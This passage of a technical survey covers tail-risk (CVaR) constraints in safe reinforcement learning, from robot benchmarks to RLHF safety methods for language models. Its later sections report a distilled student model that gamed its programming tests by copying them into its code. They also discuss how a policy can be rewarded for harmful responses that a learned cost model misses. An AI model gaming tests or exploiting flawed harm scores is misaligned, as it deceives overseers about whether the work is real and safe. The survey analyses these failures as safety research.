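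The problem is worse when disasters are rare. The earlier policy, which costs 104 with probability 0.001 and 4 otherwise, has a CVaR_0.95 of 6. About 90% of batches contain no disaster and give an estimate of 4, while a batch with one disaster gives (104 + 4 × 4)/5 = 24. If κ = 5, the policy breaks the limit, but the multiplier still falls in about nine rounds out of ten and jumps when a batch contains a disaster.

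*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses sampled episodes in this way. Its algorithm, CPPO, adds the three updates to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that restricts how far each update moves the policy. CPPO has no separate cost. It limits how low the return, which is the total discounted reward, may fall in the worst episodes. The aim is a policy that is robust to disturbed dynamics or observations. Ying and colleagues prove that the damage from such disturbances is bounded in terms of the difference in value between the best and worst states, and they use the CVaR of the return as a practical way to raise the value of the worst states.

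### Estimating the tail from the mean and variance

Other methods infer the tail from the mean and standard deviation of the cost, which they estimate using every episode. The first version of WCSAC assumes that cost follows a normal distribution, so CVaR_0.95 is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations.

Tangri and Calliess avoid that assumption with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ:

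P(D ≥ m + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²) for every t > 0.

To guarantee that at most a share 1 − α of episodes exceeds a limit κ, it is enough that

m + σ√(α/(1 − α)) ≤ κ.

At α = 0.95 the factor in front of σ is 4.36, and at α = 0.98 it is 7. Tangri and Calliess want to limit value-at-risk, but they note that the left-hand side of their condition is also the largest CVaR any distribution with these moments can have. The condition therefore also guarantees the CVaR limit.

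Here are both formulas for four policies from earlier sections, with the exact mean and standard deviation:

| Policy | True CVaR_0.95 | Normal approximation | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel route | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ridge route | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Frequent small overruns | 5 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Rare large overruns | 6 | 10.6 | 17.9 |

The normal approximation underestimates the risk of the ridge route by half. The Cantelli bound is exact for that route, because its cost takes two values with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, which gives the highest risk possible for its mean and variance. For the rare large overruns, the Cantelli bound is almost three times the true value.

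Tangri and Calliess measured how inaccurate the normal assumption can be for trained policies. On two of their tasks, the cost limit was 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a violation would be around 10^−9 and 10^−7, respectively, but the observed rates were about two million and thirty thousand times higher.

Computing the variance requires the average of D², which is not a sum of ordinary per-step costs. Tangri and Calliess solve this by tracking the accumulated cost c_t, as in the augmented state. Without discounting, each step with cost d adds d² + 2c_t d to the square of the total. For the earlier episode with costs 3, 0, 2 and 1, the steps add 9, 0, 16 and 11, which sum to 36 = 6².

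They compare the noise in the estimates using relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the quantity it estimates. For N episodes, this is proportional to 1/((1 − α)N) for CVaR and to 1/(fN) for the Cantelli condition, where f is the share of episodes with any cost. If every episode has some cost and α = 0.98, the relative variance is about 50 times smaller for the Cantelli condition, ignoring constants. On the ridge route, only 5% of episodes have any cost, so this advantage disappears at α = 0.95. The theory also assumes that costs are not too heavy-tailed. In the rare-disaster example, 90% of batches have a sample variance of zero, and in those batches the Cantelli estimate is 4, the same as the estimate from the five worst episodes.

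### Learning the quantiles

A neural network can also learn the whole distribution of future cost. It predicts a range of quantiles for each state and action, and CVaR is the average of those in the tail. To learn the 0.95 quantile, training penalises a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high, so the prediction settles at a value that about 5% of outcomes exceed. The network learns from every stored step, including steps from older policies, but its targets depend partly on its own predictions for later steps. A later version of WCSAC uses this method.

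*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* bounds the error in CVaR by δ/√(1 − α), where δ is the root-mean-square error over all quantiles. At α = 0.95, the bound is about 4.5δ. The bound is larger than δ because the tail contains only a share 1 − α of the quantiles, and in the worst case all the squared error falls within it.

These algorithms also optimise a different objective from the Lagrangian of a limit on the CVaR of a whole episode's cost. They penalise the CVaR of future cost at each stored state, and the policy doesn't observe the cost already incurred, even though that cost helps determine whether the episode ends up in the worst 5%.

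WCSAC updates the multiplier from the network's predicted CVaR, so a network that underestimates the tail also keeps the multiplier too low. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* avoids this error by using the measured CVaR of recent episode totals, but that measurement depends on a handful of episodes.

### Bounding the change in each update

Every method estimates the tail using data from the old policy, but the new policy may behave differently. Trust-region methods restrict how far each update can move the policy, measured by the average divergence between the old and new action probabilities. Constrained policy optimisation uses this restriction to bound how far the average cost can exceed its limit after each update. CVaR-CPO, one of the methods that Tangri and Calliess tested, combines trust-region updates with a learned cost distribution.

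After an update, the mean cost can exceed its limit by at most Kx, where x is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one. K is √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², where δ is the permitted divergence and γ is the discount factor for cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, K is about 1,400, so if x is 0.01, the bound allows the mean cost to exceed its limit by 14. Tangri and Calliess extend this bound to their Cantelli condition, but their experiments use undiscounted costs, for which the formula gives no finite bound.

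### Experiments that measured tail cost

The most direct evidence on CVaR limits among the main experiments of 2025 and 2026 comes from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025). They argue that risk-averse agents explore too little, because an agent that overestimates a route's cost early on may never try it. Their algorithm, ORAC, extends WCSAC with a separate exploration policy. Several networks predict reward and cost, and where their predictions differ, this policy favours actions that might bring high reward and low tail cost.

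The first test of the idea used a maze with two paths to the goal. The short path costs 2 units, or 20 if a guard is present. The long path always costs 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7, within the limit of 5, but its CVaR_0.95 is 20. An agent that limited only its mean cost took the short path in all ten training runs. WCSAC found the long path in six runs and ORAC in all ten. With a guard in only 10% of episodes, WCSAC found the long path in three runs and ORAC in eight.

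McCarthy and colleagues also tested agents on two robot tasks with a cost limit of 10 and a simulated building with a limit of 720. In the building, the agent must keep the temperature comfortable through random power cuts. The table gives averages over ten training runs. For the robot tasks, the researchers evaluated each trained agent in 100 episodes.

| Task | Method | Worst share limited | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst share |
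|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | WCSAC | 50% | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Navigation | ORAC | 50% | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| Navigation | WCSAC | 25% | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| Navigation | ORAC | 25% | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| Buttons | WCSAC | 50% | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| Buttons | ORAC | 50% | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Buttons | WCSAC | 25% | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| Buttons | ORAC | 25% | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Building | WCSAC | 5% | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
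| Building | ORAC | 5% | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

In the robot tasks, the tail cost exceeded the limit in four of the eight cases, by up to 2.7 units. The mean cost was well below 10 throughout, so a table of mean costs would not have shown these violations. The differences between WCSAC and ORAC were mostly smaller than the spread between training runs. Both did much better than the agent with an average limit, whose worst half of episodes cost 25.4 on average in navigation and 29.4 in the button task.

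Only the building task has a narrow tail among these three, and both methods met the limit there. Doing so lowered their reward below the −606 scored by the agent with an average limit. That agent's tail cost of 861 and mean cost of 773 were both above the limit.

### Experiments that measured something else

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports average cost in its main comparison, although its algorithm limits CVaR. The algorithm combines learned cost quantiles with a group of reward predictors, and adds noise when training the predictors so that they don't all settle on the same poor solution. Its average cost was below the limit of 25 on all ten simulated robot tasks. The paper claims the lowest cost in seven tasks, counting a tie with WCSAC at zero. The algorithm earned the highest reward within the limit in four tasks.

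These averages don't show whether the tail of the cost distribution met the limit. On one task, the average cost was 12.5 with an uncertainty of 23.4 across five training runs, so the runs differed widely. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1, even the average cost exceeded the limit for every method.

Tangri and Calliess measured the probability of exceeding the cost limit and allowed at most 2%. They compared their method, Canary, with CPPO and CVaR-CPO on a walking robot with a limited battery, a navigation task and a small icy grid, with 30 training runs per method. The figures are averages over the second half of training, and the fourth column gives the share of runs whose average probability was at most 2%.

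| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Walking | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Walking | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| Navigation | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Navigation | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Navigation | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| Icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Icy grid | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
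| Icy grid | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.00 |

The study doesn't report CVaR, but a method that meets a CVaR limit for the worst 2% of episodes also has a violation rate of at most 2%. CVaR-CPO and CPPO had violation rates of 3.8% and 4.8% on the walking task, so they must have broken their own CVaR limits during at least part of the second half of training.

Canary was the most cautious method and earned less reward as a result, except compared with CPPO on the walking task. In navigation, it earned less than CVaR-CPO and was no more reliable. On the walking and navigation tasks, all its runs settled at policies that still slightly violated the Cantelli condition, and most stayed below 2% only because Cantelli's inequality overestimates the risk for their cost distributions.

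Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot. As in CPPO, they limited the CVaR of the return rather than that of a separate cost. They found CPPO unstable on this task, so they restricted how much a few extreme episodes can change the policy in one update. They also cut episodes short and predicted the remaining reward. Training 2,048 simulated robots in parallel took about 15 minutes.

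Zeng and Dixit trained several policies, each for a different tail share, and let the robot choose among them after deployment. After each episode, the robot scores each policy on its record so far, adds a bonus for policies it has tried only a few times, and favours the one with the highest total. They report that the robot achieved nearly twice the average and tail return of ordinary PPO under disturbances, and that it identified the best policy within two minutes.

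During training, their limit follows a moving average of the policy's own value-at-risk, so it is not a fixed safety requirement. For returns, value-at-risk is higher than CVaR unless all the worst episodes are equally bad. Once the returns stop improving, the policy's CVaR therefore falls short of the limit in every round, and the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches its preset maximum. From then on, the method effectively applies a fixed penalty weight to returns below a threshold that moves with the policy.

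## How are tail-cost limits used in training language models?

A language model is also an agent. Each prompt and its response form one episode, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network called the reward model learns from their choices to score how helpful a response is. Safety methods add a cost model, which scores how harmful the response is.

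Both networks usually score the finished response, so the whole trajectory cost D is available after the last token. An algorithm could subtract λ(D − c)^+ from the reward at that point, without tracking a running cost. This penalized reward is not the stated training objective of any of the four later methods discussed here, although one uses it to choose among finished responses.

### Limiting the average harm score

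The starting point is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024. For a prompt x and a response y, it solves

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[D] ≤ c,

where r is the helpfulness score. The algorithm adjusts a multiplier during training, as other methods for average limits do. It also subtracts a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training.

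Harmless responses can offset harmful ones more easily here than in the robot examples, because the cost scores can be negative. In Safe RLHF, a score above 0 means a response is unsafe. Suppose 19 of 20 responses score −1 and the other scores 15. The mean is −0.2, so the policy meets a limit of 0, but its CVaR_0.95 is 15 and its expected excess over 0 is 0.75. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to limits on expected harm in general in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*.

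### A fixed penalty on the mean

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier with a fixed weight. Its training objective is

E[r(x, y)] − λ(E[D] − c)^+,

plus the KL term. The hinge acts on the mean, so the penalty in the example above would be zero. The researchers acknowledge that their objective enforces safety in expectation and not for each response. Their cost score is a probability between 0 and 1, which rules out a single enormous score. Even so, with c = 0.5, half of the responses could score 0.95 if the other half scored 0.05.

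The guarantee described earlier is that the average cost exceeds c by at most ε when λ ≥ R_max/ε. The theorem allows rewards between −R_max and R_max, but its proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative expected reward. Without this assumption, the policy's expected reward may be as low as −R_max, and the same argument works only if λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. This matters in practice because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. The theorem also omits the KL term, which lowers the policy's value and raises the required λ if the policy is far from the reference model.

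The researchers claim that a Lagrangian method can't offer such a guarantee. This is true while the multiplier is still changing, but as shown earlier, a large enough fixed weight on average cost can also enforce the limit.

The hinge moves inside, to each response, when the trained model is in use. The model generates N candidate responses, and a selection rule picks the one with the highest value of

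r(x, y) − λ(D − c)^+.

If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds c by at most ε. This guarantee applies to the individual response, but a prompt may have no safe candidate. If each of ten independent candidates is safe with probability 0.5, all ten are unsafe for about one in a thousand prompts. If that probability is 0.1, all ten are unsafe for 35% of prompts.

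The main experiments compare the method with Safe RLHF, using models with seven billion parameters. The new cost model learned from 2,500 prompt–response pairs labelled safe or unsafe, many of them involving jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the new method's responses for harmlessness in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455. A further test separated the two changes, again with human judges:

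| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

With the old cost model, the fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by only 6.3 percentage points. The new cost model raised it by 11.3 points without the penalty and by 29.6 points with it, so the penalty alone can't be credited with the 29.6-point gain.

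With a weight of 30, all responses scored as safe, but helpfulness fell sharply. Beyond a certain weight, increasing this kind of penalty further should not change the optimal policy, so the drop in helpfulness probably comes from the training process, for example from the overshooting described earlier.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's entire cost distribution with the reference model's. It starts from first-order stochastic dominance, which counts the new policy as safer if, for every level u, its cost exceeds u no more often than the reference model's cost does. Equivalently, each of its cost quantiles is no higher than the reference model's.

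The constraint they train with is weaker. Let Q_ref(q) and Q_π(q) be the q-quantiles of cost for the reference model and the new policy. The constraint is

∫ from 0 to 1 of (Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q))^+ dq ≥ κ.

The unweighted constraint adds up the improvements over all quantiles and ignores any quantile that gets worse. Suppose every response of the reference model scores 0, while 90% of the new policy's responses score −12 and 10% score 50. The improvements add up to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the constraint for κ = 10, although the worst tenth of responses has become far more harmful. The new mean is −5.8, so the policy would fail a limit of −10 on the mean. The unweighted constraint is therefore weaker than the corresponding limit on the mean. Any policy that lowers the mean by κ satisfies it, because the total improvement is at least as large as the net improvement.

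Chittepu and colleagues focus on the tail by multiplying each quantile's improvement by a weight w(q). For CVaR_α, the weight is 1/(1 − α) above the α-quantile and 0 below it. The reduction in CVaR equals the weighted improvements minus the weighted losses. If no quantile in the tail gets worse, CVaR falls by at least κ. Otherwise, the guaranteed reduction is κ minus the weighted losses. They state this condition and report that the losses typically approach zero near the end of training. A limit on the weighted improvements minus the weighted losses would be an ordinary CVaR limit and would not need the condition.

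The algorithm estimates the quantiles from sampled responses and adjusts a multiplier for the constraint. To get a smooth gradient, it rewrites the sum of improvements as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, and adds a small entropy term.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a set of human comparisons of helpfulness and harm. The reference model's mean cost was about 0, so they set κ = 10 and gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10. The table gives averages over three training runs. For the last two columns, GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. Comparisons not counted in either column were ties.

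| Training method | Safe according to the cost model | Wins against Safe RLHF | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| VaR weights | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Weights rising as a power of q | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

The policy trained with CVaR weights had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost, which can happen because the limit applies only to the tail. The reward model also rated it less helpful. Its lead on HarmBench was smaller than the spread between training runs, while weights rising as a power of q gave a clearer lead. Equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF on either measure.

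### CVaR as an objective

Liu and colleagues do not set a limit. They maximise the mean of the worst rewards, so the result is the best tail the policy can achieve, whether or not that tail is acceptable. Let G be the reward of a response, including its KL penalty. For rewards the worst outcomes are the lowest, so the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev becomes

CVaR_α(G) = max over η of { η − E[(η − G)^+] / (1 − α) }.

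The objective averages this quantity over prompts. A network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and each α, and it learns alongside the policy.

Averaging over prompts lets high rewards on some prompts offset low rewards on others, which is part of what CVaR was meant to prevent. Suppose the worst responses to 99 prompts have a reward of 1, and every response to the hundredth has a reward of −50. The objective is (99 − 50)/100 = 0.49. If the tail covered all prompts and responses together, CVaR_0.99 would be −50. The method therefore protects better against an occasional bad response to a prompt than against a rare prompt that always gets bad responses.

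The method lets one model cover many levels of caution. The user supplies α along with the prompt, and a small network uses it to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's attention parameters, which adds about 1% to the model's size. The researchers trained the model on the worst 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of responses and tested it on shares in between. They prove that if the model is within ε of the best possible result at the trained levels, it is within ε + 2Lh elsewhere in the range, where h is the largest gap between trained levels and L is a constant.

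The main baseline is RA-RLHF, a method by Chaudhary and colleagues that trains a separate model for each tail share. The main results use Pythia-70M, a very small model. For the harm task, the table gives the negative of a learned harm score, so higher values are safer.

| Training | Mean of worst 20% | Mean of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| RA-RLHF on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
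| RA-RLHF on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Separate RA-RLHF model for each share tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single model nearly matched the separate ones. An independent language-model judge preferred the separate model in 56% of comparisons at the 20% level and 53% at the 80% level. Training on a narrow tail was much better than training on nearly the whole distribution, even when the test covered the worst 80%. On a task of writing positive film reviews, however, the wide tail did better at the 80% level, scoring 0.89 compared with 0.79 for the narrow tail.

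### A worst-case limit on reasoning

In distillation, a small model, the student, learns from a larger one, the teacher. A student that is rewarded only for correct final answers can reach them through faulty reasoning. *The Weakest Link* describes a student that calculated 4.76% and rounded it to the correct 5%. To prevent this, the researchers require the student's text to stay plausible to the teacher. The cost of a token is −ln μ, where μ is the probability that the teacher gives it, and the constraint is

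max over T of (1/T) Σ_{t<T} (−ln μ_t) ≤ c, with probability one.

The average cost of the tokens so far must stay within c at every point in the response. With c = ln 4, the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities for those tokens must never fall below 1/4. Later tokens therefore can't make up for an early violation. If c = 1, a response with token costs 2 and 0 violates the limit at its first token, while one with costs 1 and 1 complies. A penalty on total cost would treat the two responses the same.

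Low costs on earlier tokens can still allow a larger error later. If the first 99 tokens have zero cost, the hundredth may cost 100c. The researchers' bound on a single error grows with its position, so the constraint is looser than the comparison with a weakest link suggests. They reject a limit on each token because harmless formatting tokens often have high costs.

If a response breaks the limit, its reward becomes −n from then on. Since the model reads the whole text before each token, and the text determines the accumulated cost, the state needs no extra variable. Only training requires the teacher. The convergence theorem has two parts:

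- As n grows, the optimal value falls monotonically to a limit.
- If the limiting problem has an optimal policy with finite value, that policy meets the constraint with probability one.

The finite-value assumption excludes limits that every policy breaks. Because rewards are bounded, it holds if at least one policy meets the limit. The feasibility check mentioned earlier, which sets c from the costs of an imitation-trained model's correct responses, is meant to provide evidence that such a policy exists. But the check pools all prompts, so the limit may be achievable for most prompts and impossible for a few. With c = ln 4, for example, if the teacher gives every possible first token a probability below 1/4, every response to that prompt breaks the limit at the first token.

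The assumption also fails for an ordinary neural network that samples from its full vocabulary. Such a network gives every token a nonzero probability, but at most four first tokens can have a teacher probability of 1/4 or more, so every such student occasionally violates the limit. Sampling only from the most likely tokens could avoid this.

The experiments used a finite penalty, n = 20, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If a compliant policy exists, this penalty still bounds how often the optimal policy violates the limit. If the optimal policy violates the limit with probability p, and each violation incurs the penalty at least once, its value is at most (1 − p) − 20p. A compliant policy has a value of at least 0, so p is at most 1/21, or about 4.8%.

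The researchers report nearly full compliance during training but much less on test problems. The table shows how many test responses met the limit c = ln 2. The first two columns are for MATH, a set of competition problems, and the third is for grade-school problems.

| Training | Qwen student, MATH | Llama student, MATH | Qwen student, school problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.2% | 65.5% | 86.2% |
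| Answer reward only | 28.6% | 14.3% | 1.0% |
| Limit of ln 2 | 86.6% | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| Limit of ln 4 | 81.3% | 56.9% | 83.9% |

Even in the best case, 13% of responses broke the limit the student was trained under. A guarantee that holds with probability one on the training problems doesn't carry over to new ones. On the school problems, the student trained under the looser limit met the stricter limit more often than the student trained under the stricter one, which suggests chance differences between training runs are large.

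The method improved reasoning slightly. With a limit of ln 4, the share of responses with a correct answer and no error found by a judge model was 30.0%, 14.1% and 65.8% in the three settings, compared with 29.5%, 12.5% and 64.0% for the best results with a soft penalty on divergence from the teacher. In a programming task, a student trained only to pass the tests learned to copy them into its code. Its solutions passed 92.0% of the time, but only 1.8% also met the judge's criteria. With the limit, 45.6% passed and 34.2% also met the judge's criteria, compared with 34.0% meeting both for the best soft penalty.

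### When the cost is a learned score

All these guarantees concern measured cost. Let H be the actual harm of a response, on the same scale as its score D. Since the positive part of a sum is never larger than the sum of the positive parts,

E[(H − c)^+] ≤ E[(D − c)^+] + E[(H − D)^+].

Penalizing the excess keeps the first term on the right at or below (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/λ. The second term is the average amount by which the cost model underestimates harm, and λ does not appear in it. If 1% of responses exceed the threshold by 10 units of harm but receive a score below it, the actual expected excess is at least 0.1 whatever the value of λ. Training can also make such responses more common. The reward model may give a high score to a harmful response that is useful to the person who asked for it, and if the cost model misses the harm, the policy receives no penalty.

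Cost models can miss unsafe responses or flag safe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested two cost models on 1,000 labelled responses from the Safe RLHF data. Safe RLHF's own model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new type of cost model, trained on the same data, missed 8 unsafe responses and flagged 22 safe ones. False alarms don't weaken a safety bound, but they make the policy give up helpful responses for no benefit.

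The researchers attribute the false alarms partly to training on comparisons. When the loss compares two safe responses, it raises the score of the slightly worse one, and the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of safety labels. In their simplified example, five responses are enough to push a safe response above the threshold.

Missed harm was more common in newly generated responses than in the labelled set. Human experts judged 56 of the 898 responses by the new policy that its cost model accepted to be unsafe, or 6.2%, compared with 8 of 452, or 1.8%, on the labelled set. The prompts and the cost model's training data differed, so this does not show that the policy learned to exploit the cost model. The error rate was even higher, at 9.2%, for responses by the Safe RLHF policy, which had trained against a different cost model.

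In *The Weakest Link*, the cost is exact but only loosely related to faulty reasoning. Across 60,000 responses, the rank correlation between the teacher's worst-case likelihood and sound reasoning was 0.23. When a sound response and a flawed one both had correct final answers, that likelihood was higher for the sound one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Choosing among more candidates makes it more likely that the user receives a harmful response the cost model missed. Suppose each candidate independently has a 2% chance of being a harmful response that passes the cost model and earns a higher reward than any safe candidate. The selection rule then picks a harmful response for 18% of prompts with ten candidates and 87% with a hundred.
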